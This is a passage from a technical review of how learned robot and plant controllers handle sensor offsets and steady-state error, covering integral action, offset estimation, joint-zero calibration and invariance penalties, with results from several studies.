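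The network's memory consisted of the last ten sets of measurements, covering 0.2 seconds, and an accumulated error for both roll and pitch. The accumulated error faded by 1 per cent at each step, so it reached back about two seconds. An accumulated error is the main component of integral action, and Bøhn and colleagues report that in simulation the network learned to use it to reduce steady-state error from disturbances.

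In flight, the aircraft followed its commands closely but with a consistent steady-state error. The error already appeared in the pilot-controlled flights on the first, calm day, so the strong wind and the repaired wing of the second day don't explain it. A conventional autopilot with integral action did not show the same error in comparable manoeuvres.

Bøhn and colleagues tried an accumulated error that didn't fade, one that faded more slowly, a separate integrator with learned gains, a different style of reward, and constant disturbances during training. Some of these reduced the error, but none eliminated it. They suggest that the network had overfitted to the simulator, and that the larger errors in flight saturated its internal units, so that more accumulated error had little effect.

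Their analysis of the trained network suggests another possibility. Near level flight, the conventional autopilot's gain on accumulated roll error was 0.052, in the direction that removes the error. The network's was −0.005, about a tenth of the size and in the wrong direction. The pitch gains had the same pattern. Bøhn and colleagues caution that these gains aren't representative, because the network's response is reversed only in a small region around level flight. But integral action has to remove the last of the error within that region.

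Greater accuracy in that region didn't increase the network's reward. The reward was at its maximum for any roll or pitch error within 3° and zero for a larger one, so an error of 2° received the same reward as no error. This can't be the whole explanation, since rewards that changed gradually with the error didn't solve the problem either.

The aircraft also rolled more slowly to the left than to the right. Bøhn and colleagues traced this to the simulated propeller, which exerted much more torque on the aircraft than the real one did. The network had learned to counteract a torque that was mostly absent in real flight, and its memory didn't correct the mistake. With a new network trained without the propeller torque, the aircraft rolled more evenly in a brief test.

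Without past measurements, the policy never learned to hold the commanded attitude consistently, even though it still received the accumulated error and its own last output. The simulator applied each command 100 milliseconds (five control steps) late, so the network couldn't work out from its last output alone which commands had yet to take effect. A history of measurements can therefore be essential for coping with delay and still fail to remove a constant error.

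### A loader that balances on two wheels

In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026) trained policies to balance a 5-tonne skid-steer loader on its front wheels. The loader is a wheeled pendulum with slow hydraulic motors, and its wheels respond about 0.24 seconds after a command. Moving its arm shifts its centre of mass, but the policies don't receive the arm's angle.

Four policies carry out the manoeuvre. The ones that swing the machine up and stabilise it receive 30 past samples of pitch, pitch rate, wheel speed and their own commands, spread over 1.8 seconds. The one that then balances and follows speed commands has a history of the same length, but only of its own commands. That task evidently didn't require past sensor readings.

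During training, the arm angle varied between 29° and 31°. Lorentz and colleagues then tested the swing-up on the real machine at three angles.

| Arm angle | Position relative to training | Successful swing-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 28° | 1° below the range | 11 of 11 |
| 31° | at the upper end | 12 of 12 |
| 34° | 3° above the range | 11 of 14 |

In the three failures, the machine overshot and came down on its bucket. All three were in the 34° group, which would happen about 5 per cent of the time if the arm angle made no difference, so the evidence for a decline is moderate. Lorentz and colleagues attribute the decline to the machine's greater inertia with the arm raised, which makes it harder to stop. The test therefore depends on inertia as well as balance angle.

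The balancing test more closely resembles a pitch offset. The real loader balanced at an average pitch about 2° smaller than in simulation, and the policy kept it within ±1.6° of its nominal position. The learned policy had no setting for the balance angle, whereas the model-based controller used for comparison needed one, which Lorentz and colleagues refined during the tests.

A controller without memory can also stay upright while drifting, so staying upright doesn't show that the policy worked out the offset. The wheel speed when the robot is meant to stand still would be more informative. No version without memory was tested on the loader, so memory's contribution is also unknown.

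The policy was trained with something like an offset that changed within an episode. The listed variation in the centre of mass was only ±2 mm fore and aft, but the simulator also pushed the machine with a force of up to 1,000 N, which was redrawn at random every three seconds. A horizontal push of that size would move the balance angle of a 5-tonne machine by up to 1.2° for as long as it lasted. In a further test, the arm moved while the loader balanced, which kept shifting its balance angle, and the loader stayed upright both in simulation and in reality.

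Lorentz and colleagues also applied the method to a 100 kg electric vehicle. Its policy had 0.3 seconds of history, and training shifted the centre of mass by up to 5 cm in each direction. Without a speed command, the real vehicle balanced with no noticeable drift. This is the best sign so far that a learned balancer with memory can stand still on hardware, but the researchers had measured the centre of mass with scales, so the remaining offset may have been small. When given a speed command, the vehicle moved consistently slower than commanded. It also did so in simulation, so an offset on the hardware can't be the main cause.

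The aircraft and the loader differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which design choice matters. But the loader's speed-following policy lost reward for any steady speed error, while the aircraft's network lost none for an attitude error below 3°. The loader also had to handle pushes that lasted several seconds and then changed. Both differences would make an estimate of the offset more useful for the loader during training.

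### What trained memories contain

None of these tests directly inspected a policy's memory for an estimate of the offset. Two analyses from 2026 examine more generally what recurrent policies store.

Leeftink and colleagues argue that the memory needs to hold only the part of the belief on which the best command depends. This part is the direction in which a small change of state would most improve the expected return, which control theorists call the co-state. For a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, it is a fixed matrix multiplied by the best estimate of the state. On this account, a balancing policy could correct an offset without any single number in its memory being equal to b, but it would need the true lean in some form, mixed with pitch rate and speed.

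They then tested whether training produces such a memory. On a nonlinear stabilisation task where they could calculate the correct co-states, the hidden states of most policies trained on reward alone contained no more information about the co-state than the robot's physical state did. When they added a training target for the hidden state, taken from the critic's gradient, the hidden states of nearly all the policies did contain more. The same target improved policies on simulated humanoids.

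The experiment shows that a policy can earn its reward without its memory acquiring the structure that the theory requires. A recurrent network is therefore weak evidence that a policy has an estimate of anything in particular. The experiment wasn't about offsets, so it doesn't show that recurrent policies fail to infer them.

Li, Wu and colleagues are more optimistic in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026). They trained recurrent policies on mazes and simple video games, and carried the memory over between episodes of the same task. The hidden states settled into repeating loops, and returned to them after the researchers disturbed the memory or the environment. Li and colleagues say that this stability suppresses nuisance variation.

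A stable memory that always returned to the same state would forget the offset, so the state it returns to has to depend on b. The running average in the pendulum meets this requirement because the pitch reading continually pulls it back to the correct value. Li and colleagues found that different behaviours have different loops. To test whether the stored pattern causes the behaviour, they also copied selected parts of a settled memory into a fresh run in a maze. With the right parts in place, the policy typically settled on its route after about 50 steps instead of 250, and scrambling those parts removed the advantage.

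A balancing robot has no restarts or repeated route to create such loops. Li and colleagues have not tested continuous control, which they note may produce other patterns, such as fixed points. But their copying experiment would suit a pitch offset well. If a policy stores its estimate of the offset, copying in the memory from a run with a 2° offset should make a robot with no offset start to roll, then slow down as new readings correct the estimate.

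## Integral action, offset estimation and calibration

Training doesn't reliably teach a policy to estimate its own pitch offset, even when the policy has enough memory. Engineers can instead build the estimate into the controller. The oldest way is integral action, which needs only one stored number and no knowledge of where the offset comes from.

### How the accumulated error cancels the offset

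Let v_cmd be the commanded speed, and let z be the accumulated speed error, so that z' = v − v_cmd. The balancing robot's controller becomes

u = k₁φ + k₂φ' + k₃(v − v_cmd) + k₄z.

If the robot is told to stand still, z is the distance it has rolled, which is the position feedback described earlier. If it is told to drive, z is how far it is ahead of a point moving at the commanded speed.

Suppose the offset is +1° and the robot should stand still.

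1. At first z is close to zero, so after a short forward jolt the robot begins to drift backwards, as it would without integral action.
2. As it rolls back, z becomes negative. The term k₄z accelerates the wheels backwards, which tips the mass forwards, and the wheels then have to drive forwards to stay under it.
3. This correction keeps changing for as long as there is a speed error, so the robot can only settle at the commanded speed.
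4. Once it has settled, z has stopped at −k₁b/k₄, the same result as for wheel position.

If we write b̂ for −k₄z/k₁, the first and last terms of the controller become k₁(φ − b̂). When the robot settles, b̂ equals the offset b, so the accumulated error z is an estimate of the offset in different units. With k₁ = 30 and k₄ = 2, the estimate changes by 3.8° for each metre of accumulated error.

A constant gyroscope bias doesn't cause drift either. It changes the value at which z settles, so b̂ includes the bias as well as the offset.

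This works only if the controller accumulates the speed error. The pitch offset doesn't corrupt the wheel speed measurement, so the robot is moving as commanded when the speed error is zero. If this controller accumulated the pitch reading instead, it would never settle, because the reading is b when the robot stands still and the sum would keep growing.

A walking robot has no wheels, so it has to estimate its speed, and integral action can't remove a constant error in that estimate.

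### Slower recovery and wind-up

With the extra term, the equation for the growth rates of disturbances is

ℓs⁴ + (k₂ − ℓk₃)s³ + (k₁ − g − ℓk₄)s² + gk₃s + gk₄ = 0.

With the gains from the worked example, the robot is stable only if k₄ is below about 6.7. The table shows the effect of k₄ on a robot told to stand still.

| k₄ | Time for a disturbance to shrink to 37% | Resting distance from target, 1° offset |
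|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 s | keeps drifting |
| 1 | 2.2 s | 0.52 m |
| 2 | 1.0 s | 0.26 m |
| 4 | 2.6 s | 0.13 m |
| 6 | 12 s | 0.09 m |
| 8 | it grows | – |

At k₄ = 1, correcting the offset is the slow part. At k₄ = 4 and above, the robot rocks back and forth about every three seconds. Even the best k₄ in the table nearly doubles the settling time.

The other drawback is wind-up, in which the sum keeps growing while the robot cannot reduce the error. If someone holds the robot still for four seconds while its commanded speed is 0.5 m/s, the accumulated error reaches −2 m. When the person lets go, the controller acts as if the pitch offset were 7.6°. The robot then has to exceed its commanded speed to make up the missing 2 m, which would take at least four seconds at Upkie's default limit of 1 m/s. The same build-up occurs when the motors are at their limit, because a larger command cannot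 reduce the error.

One remedy for wind-up is to let the sum fade, but a fading sum can hold a constant correction only if a constant error remains. If the sum fades over a time τ, the robot settles at a speed error of −k₁b/(k₃ + k₄τ). For τ = 2 seconds, the error is 0.07 m/s per degree, compared with 0.17 m/s per degree without integral action. Fading would therefore be enough to leave some error on the aircraft described earlier, although its network kept an error even when the sum didn't fade. A better remedy is to stop or reverse the accumulation only while the motors are at their limit.

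### Adding it to a learned controller

The simplest change is to give the policy z as an extra observation. The policy can then stand still at every offset, as with wheel position, because z can settle at a different value for each offset.

But the network has to learn how to use the extra observation, z. If training never includes an offset, z mostly stays near zero and the network sees few other values. With offsets of ±4° and the worked gains, z would have to settle anywhere within about ±1 m. Randomising the offset during training therefore helps, because it rewards the policy for using z and exposes it to the values z will take.

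The clearest recent comparison comes from nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnets. If the plasma is stretched vertically, a small vertical displacement grows exponentially, as the lean of an inverted pendulum does. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained with PPO to set a coil's voltage from the plasma's vertical position. The policy was trained on a simulation rebuilt from one plasma discharge and tested on another, with a target that rose by 50 mm and returned within a quarter of a second.

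Adding the accumulated error cut the policy's time-weighted tracking error by 78 per cent, from 14.14 to 3.06 (in units of 10⁻⁵ m·s²), which is equivalent to reducing a constant error from 4.5 mm to 1.0 mm. But the policy took 19 milliseconds to settle instead of 10, and the root-mean-square voltage rose by about a quarter. The same addition cut the error of a conventional linear controller by 90 per cent. Without it, that controller never stayed within 5 mm of the target long enough to count as settled.

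Xing and colleagues describe the integral term as an extra observation, a small correction to the policy's voltage, or both, and don't say which produced these results. They also ran a policy on the real machine in more than ten discharges. In the seven they compared closely, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, similar to the existing controller's. It isn't clear whether the policy had the integral term in those discharges, so the 78 per cent figure applies only to the simulation.

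Another option is to put the integrator on the output side. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, give the network two outputs for each motor or other actuator. One goes directly into the command and the other goes through a running sum:

u = u_P + T_I Σ u_I,

where T_I sets how fast the sum changes. If the total exceeds the actuator's limit, the software subtracts part of the excess from the sum, which limits wind-up. An extra penalty on both outputs guides the early part of training and then fades to zero.

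They tested this in simulations of a power grid and an electric motor, training 550 controllers of each kind for each task. The score was the average square root of the error, scaled to the system's limits. For the best controllers, the steady-state score fell from 0.0528 to 0.0273 on the grid and from 0.1236 to 0.0473 on the motor, reductions of 48 and 62 per cent. The published figures of 52 and 38 per cent appear to be the share of the score that remained. Because the score uses the square root, the error itself fell by more, about 73 and 85 per cent if the error was roughly constant.

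Training with the integrator was slower and its results varied more. On the motor, the median controller was slightly worse with the integrator than without it, although the best one was much better. A conventional controller with integral action scored 0.0002 on the same test, much better than either. One possible reason is that a conventional integrator accumulates the error itself, while the learned sum stops changing when the network's second output is zero, which need not happen exactly when the error is zero.

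Another option leaves the policy's inputs and outputs alone and puts the accumulated error in the reward. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024) did this for two simulated driving tasks in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*. They started from a reward that penalised the squared error, which becomes very flat near zero. On the car-following task, a policy that stopped 27 cm from the correct gap scored only about 1 per cent below the best achievable value.

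They added a penalty on the square of the accumulated absolute error. Counting the error from the start slowed training and sometimes prevented it from converging, so they either began counting after a set time or gave later errors more weight. The final error fell from 27 cm to between 7 and 9 mm in car following, and from 23 mm to less than 0.5 mm in a lane change.

These are the largest reductions in any of the studies, but the task was the easiest. Each policy started from one fixed state, the car ahead kept a constant speed, and there was no offset or unknown disturbance. The penalty removed errors that remained after training in a fully observed simulator. It can't make a memoryless balancing policy stand still at every offset, but it could give a policy with memory the incentive it lacks to remove slow drift. A plain penalty on the absolute error gave even better final accuracy in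 both driving tasks, but made the control jerkier.

### A guarantee for networks with an integrator

None of these experiments proves that a neural controller will remove a constant error. Pauli, Köhler and colleagues (2020), in *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers*, prove it under certain conditions. Their system is linear, with

x_next = Ax + Bu and y = Cx,

where x is the state and y is the quantity that should reach a constant target r. The command is the output of a neural network plus a gain times the accumulated error r − y. The network can receive the full state or only the error.

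The sum stops changing only when y equals r, whatever the network's weights. So if the system settles, it settles with no error, and the proof only has to show that it settles. The proof relies on the usual activation functions, such as tanh and rectified linear units, having slopes between 0 and 1. If a certain matrix inequality has a solution, a measure of the distance from the settled state shrinks at every step, and the system converges exponentially to zero error from any starting state and for any target.

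Pauli and colleagues don't model sensor bias, but a constant offset in the network's inputs has the same effect as changing the constants in its first layer. The inequality doesn't contain those constants, so the global guarantee would cover every constant pitch offset, as long as the integrator receives a correct speed reading.

However, a balancing robot can't meet the global condition with such a network. The condition covers the case where every unit has a slope of zero, as saturated units nearly do. In that case the network stops responding to its input, and the integrator can't balance an unstable robot by itself.

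Their own example is a linearised pendulum, controlled by a small network trained to imitate a more computationally demanding controller. The global condition had no solution for this example either. A weaker, local condition guaranteed zero error for target angles from −0.2 to 0.2 (about ±11° if these are radians), as long as the pendulum started close enough to the target. With a target of −1, outside this range, the pendulum fell. They then added software that replaces any target outside the guaranteed region with the nearest one inside it, and the pendulum settled at the replacement target without error.

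Offsets make the local guarantee harder to use. Each offset shifts the network's operating point when the robot is at rest, so an engineer would have to check the condition across the whole range of offsets.

### Correcting the reference from outside

Because accumulated error is an estimate of the offset, the integrator doesn't have to be inside the policy. An outer loop can calculate the offset estimate b̂ from the speed error and subtract it from the pitch reading that the policy receives. The policy then needs no retraining, and limiting b̂ to, say, ±5° limits wind-up. This is algebraically the same as adding k₄z for the linear controller, but not for a trained network, where the outer loop has to be slow enough not to destabilise the policy's response.

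The outer loop can also estimate the offset directly instead of waiting for an error to accumulate. Baek, Sim and colleagues tested this on a real wheeled pendulum on a rail in *Toward Control of Wheeled Humanoid Robots with Unknown Payloads* (2024). They attached weights of 0.8 or 1.6 kg to its pole, which shifted its centre of mass and therefore its balance angle.

The estimator is a recurrent network that reads 80 samples of position and pitch, or about 1.2 seconds of motion. When the robot starts with an unknown load, it begins to fall towards the heavier side, and the way it falls depends on the load. The network predicts the new balance angle from this motion, and the software then moves the target pitch smoothly to that angle. The controller itself is an ordinary linear one with fixed gains, not a learned policy.

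Baek and colleagues trained the estimator entirely in simulation, after making the simulator more realistic. They added a model of dry friction, delay and a dead zone around zero speed, and adjusted its parameters until simulated runs matched recorded ones. An estimator trained with domain randomisation, which varied the standard simulator's friction and damping, had an error score of 0.008 in simulation but 0.111 on the real robot. The one trained in the improved simulator scored 0.024 in simulation and 0.023 on the robot. The network trained with domain randomisation had learned a relation that didn't hold on the hardware, because the standard simulator left out important friction effects even when its parameters were varied.

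The paper calls the score a mean squared error but gives its unit as radians, so a typical real-world error could be about 1.3° if the unit is right or almost 9° if the name is right. The paper also uses 40 real runs to improve the simulator and 40 to test the estimator, and the two sets may overlap. With more history, the same network's real-world score improved from 0.042 with half the samples to 0.030 with three quarters of them.

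Using the estimated balance angle reduced the robot's RMS position error by 38 per cent on average when it was balancing in place. Its pitch error fell by 23 per cent on average but rose in one case. Without the correction, the robot tended to run to the end of the rail. When the robot followed a back-and-forth speed command, the correction reduced position error by 77 per cent, even though the researchers let the uncorrected controller settle before this test. They ran five trials for each of five load cases, which is reasonable evidence that correcting the reference works on hardware. They did not test ordinary integral action, which might have achieved much of the same improvement without an estimator.

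| Where the correction enters | Study and test | Reduction in error | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation, output correction or both | Xing and colleagues, simulated plasma position | 78% (time-weighted) | slower settling, about 24% more voltage |
| Integrating action channel | Weber and colleagues, simulated grid and motor | 48% and 62% (square-root score) | slower, less consistent training |
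| Reward | Wang, Zheng and Lin, simulated driving | 97% or more (final error) | no offset tested, inputs unchanged |
| Outer loop | Baek and colleagues, real wheeled pendulum | 38% balancing, 77% tracking (RMS position) | needs 1.2 s of motion and a realistic simulator |

The percentages use different measures on different machines, so they don't rank the methods.

### Calibrating the joint zeros

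Correcting a robot's joint zeros before it moves can remove some offsets. Measuring the joints with cameras or laser trackers is impractical when the robot needs recalibrating in the field. *Contact-Constrained Lower-Limb Joint-Offset Calibration for Humanoid Robots* (Lu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the joint encoders and an IMU in the pelvis.

The robot squats and lunges with both feet planted, so the position of one foot relative to the other stays fixed. If the joint zeros are wrong, the relative position calculated from the joint readings varies with posture. A least-squares program searches for the 12 joint corrections that make this calculated position most nearly constant. It also uses the IMU to find the vertical, and requires both feet to be at the same height with their soles level. On the real robots, four recorded stances were enough: an ordinary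 squat, a lunge to each side and a wide squat.

Errors in the hip, knee and ankle pitch joints are hard to tell apart because the joints' axes are parallel in most postures. An error of +1° at the hip and −1° at the knee, for example, leaves the foot at the same angle. Foot angles therefore determine only the sum of the three errors. Fortunately, the leg-based measure of body tilt depends on this sum, so the sum matters most for a pitch offset.

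To test this, Lu and colleagues added known errors to joint readings recorded on a real humanoid, the AGIBOT A2. The individual pitch corrections were wrong by 0.37° (RMS), but their sums were wrong by less than 0.02°. These figures measure how well the method recovers an added error, not how close the corrected zeros are to the true mechanical ones.

On recordings that the program had not used, calibration reduced the RMS difference in calculated foot height from 8.03 to 1.43 mm on the A2, and from 4.26 to 2.20 mm on a newer model, the A3. The gains were smaller in checks against outside instruments. Measured against a laser-based position estimate, the A3's vertical error during recorded walks fell by 26 per cent, and its forward error hardly changed. In a motion-capture test on another A3, the error in the angle between the feet fell from 5.2° to 4.1°.

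Lu and colleagues also ran an existing A3 walking policy in simulation with joint-zero errors of 3°. The feet landed about 1.2 m from their intended positions (RMS), and calibration reduced this to 27 mm. The robot stayed upright in all 35 trials, before and after calibration. The errors were in the joint zeros, not the IMU, and Lu and colleagues don't say how the policy was trained. But the pendulum shows the same pattern, where an offset sends the robot off course without making it fall.

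The method is less useful for a tilted IMU. If both hips have the same pitch error, both legs swing by the same amount and the calculated distance between the feet doesn't change. On the A3, only the IMU can reveal such an error, so if the IMU is tilted by 1°, the program will wrongly correct the legs by about 1°. Afterwards the two measures of body tilt agree, but both are wrong. A floor with a steady slope would have a similar effect, because the program assumes that the soles are level.

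Calibration also doesn't measure where the robot's mass is. If a 40 kg humanoid picks up a 2 kg box and holds it 30 cm in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 14 mm. At a height of 0.7 m, that is a pitch offset of 1.2°. The joint zeros are still correct and the feet still satisfy every condition in the calibration, so recalibrating would not detect the load. An integrator would start correcting the offset once the robot drifted. Baek and colleagues ran their estimator only at the start of each trial, so an estimator used that way would have to run again after the robot picked up the box.

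## Building the invariance into the controller

An integrator or a calibration routine corrects an offset that has already reached the controller. Engineers can also restrict what the policy depends on, so that an offset has less effect on its commands. For balancing, this has a drawback, because the pitch reading contains both the offset and the robot's actual lean.

### Differences between readings

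Subtracting one reading from another removes any constant that they share. For two moments t₁ and t₂,

φ(t₂) − φ(t₁) = θ(t₂) − θ(t₁),

whatever the value of b. Pitch rate and joint speeds are free of constant offsets for the same reason.

The subtraction also removes the starting lean. A robot at rest produces differences of zero whether it is upright or leaning by 1°, but the two cases need different commands. The inputs diverge only as the leaning robot falls. With ℓ = 0.5 m and the wheels still, its lean takes 0.3 seconds to grow from 1° to 2°. A memoryless policy that receives only the pitch rate and wheel speed has k₁ = 0, so it can't balance the robot.

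A policy with memory can balance using differences between pitch readings, and the running-average controller described earlier nearly does this. It responds to φ − p, where φ is the current pitch reading and p is an average of past readings. If p starts at the first reading instead of at zero, the offset b cancels at every moment, so a robot that starts upright stays where it is, however its chip is tilted. When p started at zero, with τ = 2 seconds, the robot rolled 0.35 m for each degree of offset.

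However, the robot's starting posture now matters more. Integrating the controller's equation from the start until the robot comes to rest gives the distance it rolls:

Δx = (k₁τ + k₂)θ₀/k₃,

where θ₀ is the lean at the start, in radians. With the worked gains and τ = 2 seconds, a starting lean of 1° sends the robot 0.40 m forwards. If p started at zero and there were no offset, the same lean would cost only 0.05 m. The better choice depends on whether the engineer knows the chip's mounting or the starting posture more accurately.

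A policy could also estimate tilt by starting from a known posture and adding up the measured turn rates, but the gyroscope's bias would accumulate. At 0.005 rad/s, the largest bias in the gear-driven humanoid recipe, the estimate would be wrong by almost 3° after ten seconds.

### Joint increments in place of absolute targets

The policy's outputs can carry an offset too. Most of the walking policies described so far command absolute joint angles, so a 1° error in a joint's zero shifts the commanded posture by 1°. If the policy instead commands a change from the current reading, the same error appears in both the reading and the target, and cancels.

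The joint's spring-like loop produces torque in proportion to the gap between target and reading. If each target is the current reading plus an increment, an increment of zero produces no spring torque, and the legs of a robot that has to support its own weight sag. Adding each increment to the previous target lets the joints keep producing torque, and the offset still cancels if the first target comes from the reading at start-up.

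*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, considers two identical robot arms with different joint zeros. One arm has a correct zero, and the other reads 4° too high. Both hold a joint at a true angle of 30° and then move it by 5°.

| | Correct arm | Arm reading 4° high |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angle the policy receives | 30° | 34° |
| Next target, as an absolute angle | 35° | 39° |
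| Next target, as an increment | +5° | +5° |

The offset cancels in the increment but stays in the angle that the policy receives. A network could still learn to ignore the absolute angle and move by 5°, which works for both arms, but nothing forces it to learn that rule.

The team tested this by fine-tuning π0.5, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and joint readings into arm movements. The model output changes in joint angle. A two-armed robot had to pick up a test tube, pass it from one hand to the other and insert it in a rack. Each training run used 100 demonstrations, and in some of these the team added fixed offsets to the recorded angles of all 14 joints. The robot used for testing had correct joint zeros.

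| Training demonstrations | Success at handover and insertion |
|---|---|
| 100 correct | 63.3% |
| 25 correct, 75 shifted | 66.7% |
| 100 shifted, offsets averaging zero | 20% |
| 100 shifted, offsets not averaging zero | 26.7% |

With 30 trials per row, the first two results are indistinguishable, but the gap between the second and fourth is much larger than chance would explain. So shifted data did no visible harm as long as a quarter of the demonstrations matched the test robot. The policy in the third row did badly even though its training offsets lay on both sides of the test robot's value, which they did not include. Randomisation with only a few distinct values could fail the same way, though a simulator that draws thousands of values would fill in the gaps.

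In a separate test, the robot itself had wrong joint zeros. All 30 attempts failed, even though the offset cancels in the outputs. The team didn't give the size of that offset in its account.

The Maniformer team suggest that the policy in the second row learned to rely more on its cameras than on its joint readings. They didn't measure this, but it would explain why the policy could work without an exact joint angle, because the images show how far the gripper is from the tube. A balancing robot without a camera has no similar view of its lean.

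### Penalising different responses to the same situation

A penalty can discourage a policy from depending on a nuisance parameter without removing any of its inputs. During training, the software creates two versions of the same moment that differ only in that parameter, and it penalises the policy if its network responds differently to them. The training objective then includes the same comparison used to test for action invariance.

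An early study of the idea used images. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to balance a simulated pole on a cart from pictures whose background colour could change. They minimised

L = L_RL + μ E‖f(o) − f(o')‖²,

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, o is an image with a white background, o' is the same image with a random background, f is the output of the network's last hidden layer and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The regularised agent acted only in the white version. Other backgrounds entered through the penalty alone.

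The agent trained with plain randomisation still behaved differently depending on the background colour, even though it had trained on the full range of colours. Its estimate of future reward for the same physical state had a standard deviation of 6.2 across backgrounds, compared with 3.7 for the regularised agent and 10.1 for an agent trained only on white. The randomised agent's scores also varied widely between backgrounds, and it did worse overall when the range covered half of all colours.

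A smaller experiment shows how this happens. An agent had to cross a three-by-three grid that had two equally good routes. It also received a number, +5 or −5, that had no effect on the game. Agents trained on both values chose the same route for both only 86 per cent of the time, while regularised agents always did. Both routes earned full reward, so ordinary training did not penalise agents for letting the number affect their choice. Similarly, two ways of combining the IMU and leg-joint readings can earn equal reward on a simulated robot without offsets.

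On a car-racing game with backgrounds drawn from all colours, the randomised agent failed to learn. An agent trained only on backgrounds where it scored below average, a step towards designing for the worst case, also failed. The regularised agents learned to drive well across backgrounds. On the cart, however, neither the randomised nor the regularised agent coped well with greys darker than those in its training range, so the penalty doesn't extend the range over which a policy works.

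Slaoui and colleagues limit their method to changes in appearance. The background colour never affects which action is right, but a change in the dynamics may require the agent to act differently. Penalising different responses would then discourage useful corrections, such as the change in knee target that a payload requires.

Tilting the IMU leaves the physics unchanged, as changing a colour does, but the controller can't ignore the pitch reading. In the pendulum, a 1° difference between two readings of the same lean changes the command by 0.0175 k₁. The penalty therefore pushes k₁ down, while stability requires k₁ to stay above g. The next table gives the smallest drift possible with any stable k₃ when k₂ = 8.

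| k₁ | Change in command per degree of offset | Smallest possible drift per degree |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.52 m/s² | 0.049 m/s |
| 19.6 | 0.34 m/s² | 0.043 m/s |
| 12 | 0.21 m/s² | 0.072 m/s |
| 10.5 | 0.18 m/s² | 0.17 m/s |

A mild penalty does no harm here and may help slightly. A strong penalty makes the commands more alike but worsens the drift, because a robot with little pitch feedback stays stable only if the speed gain k₃ is small. At k₁ = 12, the robot is already unstable with k₃ = 3, as used in the worked example.

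The penalty makes more sense for a policy with memory. The software could add the same constant to every pitch reading in a stored history, then compare the policy's final commands for the original and shifted versions. After a second or two of motion, the policy can infer the offset from the history, so the right command is the same in both versions. It can't do this in the first few steps, so the penalty should be weak or absent there. Slaoui and colleagues' experiments don't cover this case.

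### Matching measured sensitivities on a balancing robot

A penalty can hold a network's sensitivity near a value known to work, instead of pushing it towards zero. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps*, Kawachi (2025) did this for the Balboa 32U4, a small two-wheeled kit robot. Its 110:1 gearbox adds friction and play that simple simulators model poorly.

Kawachi first balanced the real robot with a linear controller,

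f = k_x x + k_v v + k_θ θ + k_ω ω,

written here with the signs that the robot's equations of motion require. The output f is the force that drives the wheels, x and v are position and speed, and θ and ω are pitch and pitch rate. Trial and error gave the range in which each gain worked.

| Gain | Lower limit | Chosen | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, k_x (N/m) | below 1 | 13 | 20 or more |
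| Speed, k_v (N per m/s) | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| Pitch, k_θ (N/rad) | 25 | 31 | 40 |
| Pitch rate, k_ω (N per rad/s) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0–3.0 |

The learned controller was a recurrent network with 256 hidden units. Kawachi trained it by differentiating the simulated tracking error with respect to its weights, not by reinforcement learning. At each step the software also calculated how much f would change for a small change in each input, and penalised the difference between the average of these sensitivities and the chosen gains. Because the penalty applies to the average, the network can still respond more or less sharply in particular states.

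During training, Kawachi scaled the robot's total mass, length and damping by random factors between 0.5 and 2. Kawachi also gave the controller the current values of these parameters as extra inputs, so that it would not learn a single cautious compromise for all values. Kawachi compared this controller with a network trained by plain domain randomisation.

The two networks reached nearly the same training loss in simulation, but their sensitivities differed. The regularised network's pitch-rate gain stayed below 2.0, while the plain network's varied between about 1.0 and 4.0, exceeding the gains that had worked on the robot. The plain network was stable over a much wider range of masses than the linear controller, but the real robot's mass lay near the edge of that range. The plain network's loss was lowest at a total mass of about 2 kg, although no training robot exceeded 0.8 kg. Kawachi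 attributes this to the average favouring heavier robots, which are easier to balance.

All three controllers balanced the real robot. The plain network, which had recovered fastest in simulation, kept oscillating at about 5 Hz, with pitch rates beyond ±5 rad/s. A steady swing of that speed and frequency moves the body about 9° either way. The regularised network and the linear controller mostly stayed within ±2.5 rad/s and had no such oscillation. Their recoveries after a disturbance closely matched the simulated ones.

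Kawachi doesn't tabulate settling times in seconds, and reports that the learned controllers matched the well-tuned linear controller but didn't beat it. The hardware evidence comes from one robot, and the networks tested on it were selected after a few training reruns to weed out unstable ones. Each controller also had its own hand-set factor for converting force into motor voltage. For the same commanded force, the plain network's factor gave a quarter less voltage than the regularised network's, so a higher setting doesn't explain the plain network's oscillation.

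The benefit of telling the controller the robot's parameters is less clear. On the real robot, Kawachi supplied a wheel-damping value of about 17 kg/s, though training had never gone above 6, because that value gave the widest stable region in simulation. The input was therefore used more to tune the controller than to describe the robot. It is also unclear whether the plain network received the same inputs, so the improvement can't be credited to the sensitivity penalty alone.

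Kawachi didn't vary the pitch offset, but we can predict its effect from the gains. With a 1° offset, the linear controller would come to rest where k_x x cancels k_θ b, about 4 cm from its target. A network with the same sensitivities near rest would do roughly the same. The penalty makes the response to an offset predictable but doesn't remove it. Reducing all four gains by the same factor wouldn't reduce the resting error, because that error depends on the ratio k_θ/k_x.

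The training did include a disturbance that resembles a pitch offset. The simulator added a constant force, chosen at random for each run, to the controller's output. If the force's standard deviation of 1 is in newtons, a force of that size has the same effect on the linear controller as a pitch offset of about 1.8°. Training with this force should teach a network to keep the robot upright despite a small offset, though not necessarily at its target position.

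### A built-in invariance and a joint offset

A network's structure can make it exactly invariant to one change while leaving it sensitive to a closely related one. *Screw Attention* (Magassouba, 2026) describes a network for robot arms that is built around the geometry of rigid bodies. Engineers describe each link of an arm relative to a set of axes, and the choice of axes is only a convention. The network converts every quantity into the axes of the link that uses it, so choosing different axes has almost no effect on its commands.

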